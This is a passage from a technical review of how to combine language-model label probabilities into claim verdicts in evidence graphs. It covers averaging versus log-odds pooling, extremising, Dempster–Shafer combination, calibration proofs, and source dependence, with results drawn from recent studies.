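If half the passages have unanimous support and half unanimous opposition, a constant answer of (0.5, 0, 0.5) scores 0.5 on every passage, and a model that reproduces each passage's shares scores 0. For the "sorry" votes, an answer of (1, 0, 0) scores 0.52. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023 and found average distances between 0.24 and 0.57. Neither token probabilities nor repeated samples were consistently closer to the votes. The measure needs many readers per passage. The standard error of an evenly split share is 0.05 with 100 readers but 0.22 with five, so with five readers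 even a perfect model would appear inaccurate.

The choice of outcome should depend on what the claim score is for. If the score is meant to predict a trained fact-checker's verdict, the outcome should be the label that fact-checkers agree on, and disagreement among untrained readers is noise. If it is meant to reflect how the public would read the evidence, the outcome should be the share of readers who choose each label. The "sorry" votes would then give a signed weight of only 0.08, so the graph would again need the variance to show the conflict. The score doesn't measure strength of support in either case, because 100 readers can all agree that a worthless passage supports a claim.

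### Label probability as a proxy for strength

The best argument for using label probabilities despite these distinctions is that strength and certainty tend to go together. Strong results are often easy to recognise, and weak ones come with hedges that make "support" less certain. A rough proxy may also be good enough when the alternative is to have experts grade every passage. The evidence partly supports this argument.

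In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the true/false token probabilities had rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.86 with judged degree. The correlation for Uncertain NLI was 0.68, which means that about three in four pairs of items are in the right order if both quantities are roughly normally distributed, compared with half by chance. Judged degree is also related to agreement among readers. Wang and colleagues scored the ChaosNLI votes by counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.2 and contradiction as 0. Their trained model's estimates had rank correlations with these scores of 0.90 on the SNLI items and 0.80 on the MNLI items.

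But readers in these tests judge how probable a statement is given a text they take as true. None of the tests mixes reliable and unreliable sources, where certainty is most likely to fail as a proxy for strength. The blunt newspaper column, for instance, outweighs the careful long-running study. If scientists hedge more than columnists, certainty may rise with strength within each kind of source and still be higher for columns than for studies, even though the studies give stronger support.

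For a first look, a builder can test this on about 200 passage-claim pairs from the graph, drawn from every kind of source. People who know the subject, and who can't see the model's weights, judge how far each passage should shift the odds of its claim, or compare two passages at a time. With 200 pairs, a correlation near 0.7 between their judgments and the weights has a standard error of about 0.04. The builder should compute the correlation separately for each kind of source, then compare passages that have similar weights but come from different kinds.

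Suppose the average log-ratio per unit of signed weight is 0.2 for columns and 1.5 for studies. The signed weight could then serve as a proxy for the log-ratio within each kind of source but not across kinds, and the importance factor could correct for the difference. Multiplying by 0.2 and 1.5 changes the column's weight from 0.88 to 0.18 and the study's from 0.50 to 0.75. If the correlation between signed weight and log-ratio is low even within one kind of source, no such factor will help, and the graph needs a separate estimate of strength on each edge.

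## Rules for combining scores into one verdict

One common rule for reaching a verdict averages the signed edge weights. For the four coffee passages, the mean is 0.245, which becomes (1 + 0.245) / 2 = 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another common rule divides each passage's probability of support by its probability of oppose, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results.

| Passage | Support ÷ oppose | Log-odds |
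|---|---|---|
| A, newspaper column | 45 | 3.81 |
| B, long-running study | 6 | 1.79 |
| C, trial | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| D, review | 1 | 0 |
| Combined | 90 | 4.50 |

Odds of 90 to 1 equal a probability of 0.989. The same label probabilities give either a modest lean toward one verdict or near certainty, depending on the rule used to combine them.

### What each rule assumes

The sum of the log-odds is meant to measure how far all the passages together should move someone who started undecided. Unlike the mean, which describes the typical passage, it reflects how much evidence has accumulated. If the graph had two passages like each of the four, the sum would double to 9.0, a probability of 0.9999, while the mean would stay the same.

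*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. Averaging is right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a probability of 0.30 if it means the English city and 0.80 if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim's probability is the average, 0.55. But if 0.30 and 0.80 come from two observers who started at 0.50 and saw independent evidence about the same claim, adding the log-odds gives the right probability, 0.63.

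A third rule gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, which for 0.30 and 0.80 is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. DF-QuAD, a scoring rule for argument graphs, applies the same formula to each side of an argument. If the coffee passages' labels vary independently, the chance that at least one supports the claim is 0.98 and the chance that at least one opposes it is 0.81. Both can be high because they are probabilities about how the passages relate to the claim, not about whether the claim is true.

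The long-running study and the trial both bear on the same claim, so they are not alternatives in the Cambridge sense. Their average fairly describes how the passages lean, but there is no reason to treat it as the probability that coffee lowers the risk. Averaging suits repeated readings of a single ambiguous passage, because only one reading is right. A graph can therefore sensibly average within an edge and use another rule across edges.

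Counting correct verdicts may not show which rule is better. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports, the average, the average of the log-odds and the sum of the log-odds always fall on the same side of 0.5, so they give the same verdict. With three reports, the rules can disagree. Reports of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.25 have an average of 0.49, but adding their log-odds gives a probability of 0.84, because one very confident report outweighs two moderate ones.

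### Why an average of calibrated probabilities is not calibrated

A weighted average of two calibrated probabilities for the same event is not calibrated unless the two are always equal. To prove this, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let p and q be the two probabilities, and let m = wp + (1 − w)q be their weighted average, with w between 0 and 1.

Among the cases that receive a particular value of p, the event happens with frequency p, so the average of pY in those cases is p². Over all cases, E[pY] = E[p²], and likewise E[qY] = E[q²]. Therefore

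E[mY] = wE[p²] + (1 − w)E[q²]

If m were calibrated too, E[mY] would equal E[m²]. But multiplying out the square gives

E[m²] = wE[p²] + (1 − w)E[q²] − w(1 − w)E[(p − q)²]

The last term is positive if p and q sometimes differ, so E[m²] is too small and m cannot be calibrated. This shortfall also means that the average, m, is underconfident. On the whole, the event happens more often than m predicts when m is high and less often when m is low.

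Suppose a claim is true half the time, and two observers with independent evidence are each right 80% of the time. Each reports a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 that the claim is true, and both are calibrated.

| Reports | Share of cases | Average | How often the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 94% |
| One of each | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 6% |

Hora proved a result of this kind in 2004 for forecasts of continuous quantities. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved it for probabilities of an event and recommended passing the average through a fitted curve taken from the beta distribution. In the example, one curve from this family, 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵, turns 0.80 into 0.942, almost exactly the true frequency, and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

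An average can have a better Brier score than its inputs even when it is uncalibrated. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that the Brier score of an average equals the average Brier score of its inputs minus their disagreement. For two inputs p and q with weights w and 1 − w, the disagreement is w(1 − w)(p − q)². In the example, each observer scores 0.160 and their average scores 0.131. Adding the log-odds instead would lower the score to 0.118.

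Averaging can do better than adding log-odds when the inputs are overconfident. Suppose the same two observers report 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is then correct in every row of the table, whereas adding their log-odds gives 0.996 when both report 0.94. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) explains the success of averaging in practice this way, since forecasts are often too confident. Language models are often overconfident too. *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), found that more elaborate weightings rarely beat simple averages, though most of that evidence concerns forecasts of quantities, not probabilities.

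### Adding log-odds and subtracting the prior

The case for adding log-odds comes from Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability of the claim before anyone reads a passage, and let pᵢ be its probability given passage i alone. Writing LRᵢ for the passage's likelihood ratio, as defined earlier,

odds(pᵢ) = odds(π) × LRᵢ

Suppose the passages are independent among true claims and also among false ones. Their likelihood ratios then multiply:

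odds(all passages) = odds(π) × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Replacing each LRᵢ with odds(pᵢ) / odds(π) and taking logarithms gives the rule:

log-odds(all passages) = Σ log-odds(pᵢ) − (n − 1) × log-odds(π)

Every pᵢ already includes the prior, so a plain sum counts it n times, and the last term removes the extra copies. The coffee total of 4.50 assumes a prior of 0.5, which has log-odds of 0 and needs no correction. Other priors give very different results from the same four passages.

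| Prior in each pᵢ | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9998 |
| 0.5 | 0.989 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |

A higher prior lowers the answer because the pᵢ are fixed here, so a higher prior means that each passage added less. For example, the odds of 6 to 1 for the long-running study are a probability of 0.86. A reader who started at 0.9 and ended at 0.86 has become less confident in the claim.

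Label probabilities fit this derivation badly because they are probabilities of a label, not of the claim, so there is no obvious prior to subtract. The nearest substitute is the average log-odds the model gives to passages that carry no evidence either way. If that average is 0.4, a builder can subtract 0.4 from every edge, sum the results, and then add the log-odds of the real prior once. This removes a constant bias, but the adjusted weights still measure certainty about labels rather than strength of support.

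Dividing support by oppose also ignores the neutral probability. A passage with (0.010, 0.989, 0.001) is almost certainly irrelevant, yet its odds are 10 to 1, and its log-odds of 2.30 exceed those of the long-running study. One fix is to split the neutral probability equally between the two sides before dividing, which reduces the passage's log-odds to 0.02. In the coffee example, this change alone lowers the combined probability from 0.989 to 0.95.

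The newspaper column supplies 3.81 of the total log-odds of 4.50. Without it, the odds would be 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Under averaging, removing the column lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.52. The column is the weakest source but has the most influence under both rules, and when log-odds are added, it brings the verdict close to certainty.

### Rules between the average and the sum

Extremising multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the combined probability away from 0.5. A factor of 1 gives the plain average of the log-odds, and a factor equal to the number of scores gives their sum. For the coffee passages, the average log-odds is 1.125, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. A factor of √3, which some forecasting systems use, raises that probability to 0.88. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, shows that extremising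 is the same as averaging the log-odds and then applying Platt scaling without a constant.

No single factor for multiplying the average log-odds suits claims with different numbers of passages. Tammet and colleagues show that if every passage's reported log-odds are k times too large and the evidence is independent, each passage's log-odds should be divided by k before adding. For n passages, this is the same as multiplying the average by n/k. If k is 2, four passages need a factor of 2, which gives 0.90 for the coffee claim, and 20 passages need a factor of 10. Shared evidence would lower the right factor below n/k.

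A fixed factor has also made forecasts worse in practice. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a test of √3 on language models' averaged forecasts, based on the view that such models give probabilities too close to 0.5. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Forecasts for questions and their negations also became less consistent, with the squared error rising from 0.047 to 0.076.

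Fitting the factor to past outcomes is safer. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that fits both a multiplier and a constant. On a benchmark with nine sources of questions, it also fits a small extra constant for each source. An evidence graph could likewise fit an extra constant each for columns, trials and reviews. But recalibration doesn't replace pooling. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compares pairs of weaker models, pooled by a learned weighted average, with single models corrected by Platt scaling. The best corrected model matched or beat the best pair in only 2 of 16 groups of comparisons.

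Another approach gives each item its own factor. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Count Evidence, Not Sentences*, split long social media posts into sentences and multiply each sentence's log-odds by

weight = 1 − entropy / log(number of labels)

Tempered Evidence Fusion gives a sentence a weight of 1 when the model is certain and 0 when all labels are equally probable. With two labels, a sentence at 0.6 has a weight of 0.03 and one at 0.9 has a weight of 0.53. After multiplying each weight by the sentence's log-odds, the second sentence counts 99 times as much as the first, compared with 5.4 times under plain log-odds. This helps when a few sentences state the writer's position and the rest are background. It also magnifies the influence of any sentence that the model labels confidently but wrongly.

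Wu and colleagues tested the method on 8,358 Chinese and English posts, with five models choosing between two opposing positions. Its accuracy was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than the best of three alternatives: labelling the whole post at once, taking a majority vote of its sentences, and averaging the sentences' probabilities. When the researchers summed the log-odds without entropy weights for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the stronger models, average accuracy fell below that of averaging the probabilities in both languages. The posts may have favoured the method, because AI agents had rewritten some ambiguous ones to make the position explicit.

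The formula can't handle a neutral label without changes. The tea passage's label probabilities, (0, 1, 0), have zero entropy, so the passage gets full weight. The published version scores each label separately and caps log-odds at 10. On the four coffee passages, support scores 1.3 and neutral scores −2.3. Adding the tea passage would lower support by 10 and raise neutral by 10, so one irrelevant passage would decide the verdict.

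### Asking for likelihoods, or estimating them

Rules that add log-odds need likelihood ratios, so a builder can try to get those directly instead of extracting them from label probabilities. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for forecasting questions. A language model reads each piece of evidence without seeing the others and picks a verbal label for how well it fits each possible answer. A fixed table converts these labels into likelihoods. The prior comes from historical data or from a separate call in which the model sees no evidence, and a program multiplies it by the likelihoods. The prior enters only once, so no extra copies of it need to be subtracted.

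The table compares LEAP with two other ways of using the same evidence, and with a version that has no prior.

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt containing all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average of probabilities | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |

Averaging alone achieved three quarters of LEAP's improvement in ECE and about half of its improvement in Brier score. Without the prior, LEAP did worse than a single prompt. The exact strength of the likelihoods mattered much less, since halving all of them raised ECE only to 0.101 and doubling them raised it only to 0.109. The results above come from one model and a subset of the questions. In the main comparison of five models, LEAP improved accuracy for all five but the Brier score for only three. LEAP also relies on keeping only one item from each common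 source, and ECE rose to 0.158 when this step was removed.

The alternative is to estimate likelihood ratios from past cases. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) treats the model's error rates as measurable. Suppose the model labels 90% of sources as supporting a claim when the claim is true and 20% when it is false. A support label then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 and adds 1.50 to the log-odds. A source without that label has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.8 = 1/8 and subtracts 2.08.

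This exposes a fault in rules that add up weights and accept a claim once the total passes a fixed threshold. For example, if a claim has a prior of 0.2 and two of the three sources the model read report support, the probability of the claim is 0.39. If the model read six sources and two report support, the probability is about 0.001, because four sources failed to support the claim instead of one. The count of supporting sources is 2 in both cases. As the model reads more sources, less probable claims can pass the threshold, an effect Wu calls count-scale drift.

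Whether a neutral passage should count against a claim depends on why it is neutral. A trial that tested for an effect on diabetes and reported no clear effect is some evidence against the coffee claim, since a true effect would often have shown up. The tea passage is not evidence against the claim, because nobody would expect it to mention diabetes. Wu makes a similar distinction between a source the model read and one the search never retrieved.

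Hand-set weights can also rank claims in the wrong order. Suppose weak readers report support for 55% of true claims and 35% of false ones, and better readers for 75% and 25%. If every report has a weight of 0.3, a claim with three supporting reports from weak readers scores 0.9, and a claim with two from better readers scores 0.6. But their log-odds are 1.36 and 2.20, so the second claim should rank higher. Wu's own system uses hand-set weights like these, and none of the experiments compares combining rules, so the case for estimated weights is mathematical.

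A simple version for an evidence graph would add up the probabilities of support, neutral and oppose for each past claim, then use logistic regression to predict from the three totals whether the claim was true. The fitted coefficients serve as log-likelihood ratios and the constant as the prior. For the coffee claim, the totals are 2.15, 0.68 and 1.17. If the coefficients were 0.7, −0.1 and −0.9 and the constant 0, the log-odds would be 0.38, a probability of 0.59. Fitting this model requires claims whose truth is known, whereas the corrections described earlier need labelled edges. By the rule given for those corrections, estimating four numbers from 200 claims would add only about 0.01 to the log loss.

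### Dempster–Shafer combination

Dempster–Shafer theory divides each source's total mass of 1 between "true", "false" and "don't know". To combine two sources, a program multiplies every mass from the first by every mass from the second. The product of "true" with "true" or "don't know" counts towards "true", and "false" works the same way. The product of two "don't knows" counts towards "don't know". "True" with "false" is a contradiction, so the program discards those products and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

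In an example from Tammet and colleagues, one source assigns 0.8 to true, another assigns 0.3 to false, and each assigns the rest to "don't know". The contradiction is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Removing it leaves 0.56 for true, 0.06 for false and 0.14 undecided, which rescale to 0.74, 0.08 and 0.18.

If neutral counts as "don't know", the four coffee passages combine to 0.92 for true, 0.08 for false and 0.002 undecided. The rule discards 79% of the total mass as contradictory, which the final numbers don't show. Tammet and colleagues show that discarding contradictions is correct if two opposing sources can never both have decisive evidence. But medical studies often conflict, and a reader would want to know when they do.

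### A test on court cases

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) compares several of these rules on real cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the task was to predict whether the court had found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each read 200 cases, half with a violation and half without. They gave a probability for each whole case and scored each of its roughly 20 to 25 paragraphs of facts from 0 to 1 for how far it leaned towards a violation. The table gives the ECE of three ways to reach a verdict.

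| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the whole case | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Paragraph scores combined by Bayesian odds and Dempster–Shafer | 0.457 | 0.463 |
| Mean of the paragraph scores | 0.160 | 0.125 |

Fusion more than doubled the calibration error, while averaging the same scores avoided this increase. Fusion didn't improve the ranking of cases either. Its AUROC was 0.816 for Claude and 0.783 for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.830 and 0.851 for the models' direct answers. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, and recommends a system for deciding which cases need human review, but the negative result on fusion doesn't obviously serve the company's commercial interests.

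Saka blames a mismatch of priors. In the training data, 89.8% of cases were violations, and the Bayesian formula uses that figure as its prior although only half of the 200 test cases were violations. According to this explanation, the prior drags the probabilities towards the majority class, which is violation. The printed formula does the opposite. It is the log-odds rule derived above, with π = 0.898, so each paragraph contributes

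log-odds(score) − log-odds(0.898) = log-odds(score) − 2.18

A paragraph with a neutral score of 0.5 therefore subtracts 2.18 from the log-odds of a violation, and only scores above 0.898 raise them. A case with 25 neutral paragraphs ends up with log-odds of about −52.

Saka's worked example confirms that the formula makes probabilities too low. The court had found a violation, and Claude gave the case's nine paragraphs scores from 0.56 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.791. The log-odds of the scores add up to 15.42, and subtracting 8 × 2.18 leaves −1.98, a probability of 0.12. Saka also reports that the undamped formula gave 96% of cases a probability of exactly 0.000. If nearly every case gets a probability near 0 and half are violations, the ECE will be close to 0.5, as it was here.

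The prior was wrong for the sample, but the larger mistake was to treat the scores as probabilities that already included the prior. The instructions were to score how far a paragraph leaned towards a violation, so a model would naturally give a neutral paragraph 0.5. Switching to a prior of 0.5 would fix the neutral point but not the overconfidence. The nine paragraphs would then have combined log-odds of 15.42, a probability of 0.9999998, even though their facts all belong to one story.

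Saka proposes dividing the paragraphs' total contribution by the square root of their number before adding the prior. In the worked example this gives 0.69, which is the correct verdict. But the neutral point stays at 0.898, so 25 paragraphs at 0.5 would still give a probability of about 0.0002. Using the mean avoids this problem, and Saka considers it an equally good choice.

Saka tested the rules separately on 1,000 cases, using a simple word-frequency model to score the paragraphs.

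| Rule | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.834 | 0.111 |
| Bayesian odds | 0.817 | 0.222 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.541 | 0.150 |

Dempster–Shafer ranked the cases barely better than chance, and about three quarters of its most confident predictions were wrong. Saka attributes this to saturation, where combining a long chain of evidence pushes the result close to 0 or 1. Each paragraph had 0.25 of its weight assigned to "don't know". If the other 0.75 was split according to the paragraph's score, 25 paragraphs that each scored 0.6, only slightly towards a violation, would combine to 0.998.

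A second mismatch may have contributed. The word-frequency model learned from paragraphs that mostly came from violation cases, so it probably gave uninformative paragraphs a score near 0.9. The Bayesian formula treats about the same score as neutral, which would explain why it ranked this model's cases well. If Dempster–Shafer split the mass by score, it would have counted each of those paragraphs as strong evidence of a violation, and its totals would have depended heavily on how many paragraphs a case had. The failure might be less severe with a model whose neutral point is 0.5, but Saka gives no separate result for Dempster–Shafer with the language models' scores.

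Before relying on a log-odds or Dempster–Shafer rule, a builder can catch either mismatch by running the rule on passages known to be irrelevant. The combined probability should stay at the prior, however many passages there are.

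## Evidence and errors that are not independent

Adding log-odds gives the right probability only if the passages are independent among true claims and among false ones. Evidence graphs often break this condition in one of two ways. The first is source dependence, where several passages come from one source, as when a column, a press release and a review all repeat the same trial. The second is shared scorer error. One model with one prompt usually scores every edge, so its mistakes on different passages can be in the same direction. The two problems need separate fixes, because a better scorer does not make copies independent and a complete record of where each passage came from does not improve the scorer.

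### Calibrated edges with an overconfident total

Suppose half of a set of claims are true, a study reaches the right conclusion about 80% of them, and newspaper columns repeat the study faithfully. A model that reads one supporting column and gives the claim a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated. A probability of 0.8 is also correct for any other supporting column about the same study when read alone. But combining the columns as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 for each one, even though the repeats add no new evidence.

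| Columns repeating the study | Probability from adding log-odds | How often the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.985 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.999 | 80% |

Checking edges one at a time can't reveal this error, and recalibrating them can't remove it, because each edge is already right exactly as often as it should be. A builder would have to compare the totals for whole claims with the truth.

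### One scorer's errors on every edge

A builder can subtract a constant bias, but other shared errors vary from claim to claim. A model might treat "lower blood sugar" as "less diabetes", and so overrate most passages about coffee while underrating passages about another claim. Its average error over a mixed set of labelled edges could then be zero, so subtracting the average would not correct the errors on either claim.

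Suppose a signed weight has a typical error of 0.2, and the errors on any two edges of the same claim have a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the typical error of the mean weight.

| Edges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

When errors are correlated, nearly all the possible improvement comes from the first ten edges. Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between edges, so the error stays above 0.2 × √0.3, or about 0.11, however many edges the builder adds.

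The two kinds of dependence can also reinforce each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when the error matches an answer they already find plausible.

### How many independent sources the evidence is worth

Suppose each of k sources gives an estimate equal to the truth plus a normally distributed error. Every error has the same variance v, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The variance of the average is then v[1 + (k − 1)r]/k. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of v/n, and setting the two equal gives

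effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Ten sources with a correlation of r = 0.3 are therefore worth 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent sources. A hundred are worth about 3.3, and the total can't exceed 1/r, or about 3.33, however many sources are added.

Wu uses this formula as an approximate discount for groups of sources with a shared origin. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that the discount is exact under the Gaussian assumptions above. Label probabilities don't meet those assumptions, so the discount is still approximate for an evidence graph.

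The effective number can serve as the extremising factor. For the four coffee passages, a correlation of 0.3 gives an effective number of 2.1 and a probability of 0.91, compared with 0.989 when the evidence is summed as if the passages were independent.

Bara also measured both kinds of dependence in one experiment. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue. The figures in a memo deviated at random from the true revenue, and the model made its own errors in combining them. Bara collected up to 32 readings of the same memo and computed a 95% interval as if the readings were independent. The interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one reading, but only 26.3% of the time with 32.

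Allowing for the shared memo raised coverage for 32 readings to at least 85%, but the intervals were still too narrow because the model tended to repeat its mistakes (the correlation between its reading errors was 0.719). Allowing for this correlation as well brought coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of readings. Bara's variance estimates imply that 32 readings of one memo gave about as much information as 1.2 independent reports, compared with about 2.8 if the reading errors had been independent.

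### Artificial cases with exact answers

The degree of dependence in real evidence is rarely known, so Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases where it is. Each case has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and two sources with three reports each. Each source has its own reading of the state, which may be wrong. Each report repeats its source's reading but may flip it. Every report has a 65% chance of being correct, but the dependence varies. Dependence is defined as the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are correct.

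With a dependence of 0, the source's reading is always right and each report errs separately, as if one laboratory had run three separate trials. With a dependence of 1, the reports are exact copies of a reading that may be wrong. At 0.3, the source is right with probability 0.749 and each report flips its reading with probability 0.199. If the state is 1, the chance that all three reports give 1 is

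0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

If the state is 0, the chance is 0.135. The likelihood ratio is 2.87, which adds 1.054 to the log-odds. A single report adds ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619, so the three together provide as much evidence as 1.054/0.619 = 1.702 independent reports. The last column below applies to a prior of 0.5.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Gaussian formula | Probability if all six reports agree |
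|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 | 0.892 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 | 0.829 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.775 |

The Gaussian formula overstates the value of agreement by 10% at a dependence of 0.3 and by 7% at 0.6. Its error is larger when a source's reports split two to one. In these cases, dependence reduces the value of agreement but not of such a split, which is worth exactly one report for the majority side at any dependence below 1. The formula would count the split as only 0.625 of a report at a dependence of 0.3.

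Shao and colleagues then computed how far several simple rules fall from the exact probability. The table gives the mean squared distance.

| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Keep each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| One majority vote per source | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Remove identical sentences | 0.0343 | 0.0258 | 0.0233 | 0.0182 |
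| Fixed discount for overlap | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

If the dependence is unknown, one majority vote per source is the safest of the five rules, because its largest error is 0.0188 and every other rule's is at least 0.0296. It beats keeping the earliest report because, in a two-to-one split, the earliest report is in the minority a third of the time. Removing identical sentences fails even for exact copies, because when both sources state the same value in the same words, the rule deletes one of them and loses real agreement. These figures depend on the design, and another rule could do better if sources had more reports or higher reliability.

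### Telling a model to count each source once

The same study tested an instruction to count each source's earliest report once and ignore the source's other lines. Four commercial models answered 2,976 cases with and without this instruction. The prompts gave the prior, the reliability, the dependence and how the reports arose, which was enough to compute the exact probability. The table shows the results when the reports were independent.

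| Model | Error without instruction | Error with instruction | Answers matching the rule, of 744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0000 | 0.0441 | 744 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0000 | 0.0441 | 744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 | 727 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0789 | 0.0648 | 165 |

Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the exact probability in almost every case. The instruction made them discard four of the six reports, and because they followed it perfectly, their answers had the same error as the rule. GPT-6 Luna had mostly repeated the prior instead of using the reports. It followed the instruction poorly, but its answers still moved closer to the exact probability on average.

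Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies of a report as 2.9 reports instead of 1. The instruction therefore lowered its error from 0.0312 to 0.0010 when the reports were copies, but raised it when they were independent. A rule helps a model that follows it faithfully only if the model's error without the rule is larger than the rule's own error. Builders can check whether the instruction helps, even if they don't know how dependent their reports are, by comparing Brier scores with and without it on labelled cases.

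A milder note told the models that copies add nothing, that other reports that share a source may add something, and to avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It usually helped little but almost never did harm, and the largest average loss was 0.0002.

The near-perfect results also relied on giving the models numbers that no one supplies for a real set of news reports or medical papers. In a later run on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words and withheld the error rates. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact probability in 319 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers.

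### Recognising a shared source without using it

Shao and colleagues discuss several studies that use more natural material. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat two papers from one clinical trial as two studies. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the model already had the main report of the STRIVE trial. When asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten calls. But when it weighed the evidence in a separate call, it marked a later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration all five times. The same happened for two other drug claims.

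In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) compared 13 models on invented disputes between sources. Changing whether the reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. Swapping the sources' track records reversed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time, so it was using information about the sources. A model's general ability is thus a poor guide to whether it will discount shared evidence.

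These failures occur when a model reads all the evidence together. An evidence graph usually scores each passage separately, so the model cannot detect a copy, and the program counts it twice when adding the weights. Giving the scorer a summary of earlier passages does not easily solve this, because each new score then depends on the earlier ones, as Wu points out. It is cleaner to ask the model which passages share a source and leave the arithmetic to the program. GPT-5.5's success at the direct question is encouraging, but it had to choose between only two papers and was shown the source details, while a graph with 100 passages has 4,950 pairs to check.

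### Removing copies

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many matching articles were outside the sample. Most of the copies labelled in the study came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndication.

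They also measured how much copies of a report sway older models. When a false claim about an invented person appeared in one report, Microsoft's phi4 accepted it 21% of the time. The rate rose to 90% with three identical reprints from different outlets. Adding a note that all the reprints came from one wire story did not significantly change phi4's rate, but with the note Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims.

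Removing copies before the model saw them worked better. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, keeping one report from each group of copies cut phi4's acceptance of false claims from at least 57% to 9%. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, a smaller model.

Copies are hard to find. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that language models had reworded. A second test, which looked for names missing from the earlier article, detected most reworded versions but only 17% of naturally occurring articles derived from the same source.

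Bara shows that no method based on the reports alone can always work. Suppose two reports agree and each is right 70% of the time. The probability of the claim is 0.70 if one copied the other and 0.845 if they are independent, even though the text of the reports is identical in both cases. In another experiment, Bara grouped reports by the similarity of their written explanations. Changing the style of the explanations altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while changing the true number of source documents from one to four altered it by only 0.04. Similar wording is a reason to check for a shared source, but trial registration numbers, agency credits and citations are better evidence of one.

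### Grouping passages by source

Grouping passages by source limits how much each source can add to the total, while keeping details that appear in only one of its reports. It can also reverse a wrong verdict. Suppose three articles repeat one study and each adds 1 to the log-odds, while two independent trials each subtract 1. The plain sum is 1, which favours the claim, but counting the study once gives −1, which goes against it.

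When a language model weighs the evidence itself, grouping reports by source may have no effect unless the prompt also says how to use the groups. Listing reports under source headings lowered the average error in Shao and colleagues' cases by less than 0.002. Krishna and colleagues supplied trial identifiers and told the models to combine evidence by trial. For two new medical claims, this cut GPT-5.5's overcounting from four in five calls to none, and the model still counted the independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, still overcounted every time.

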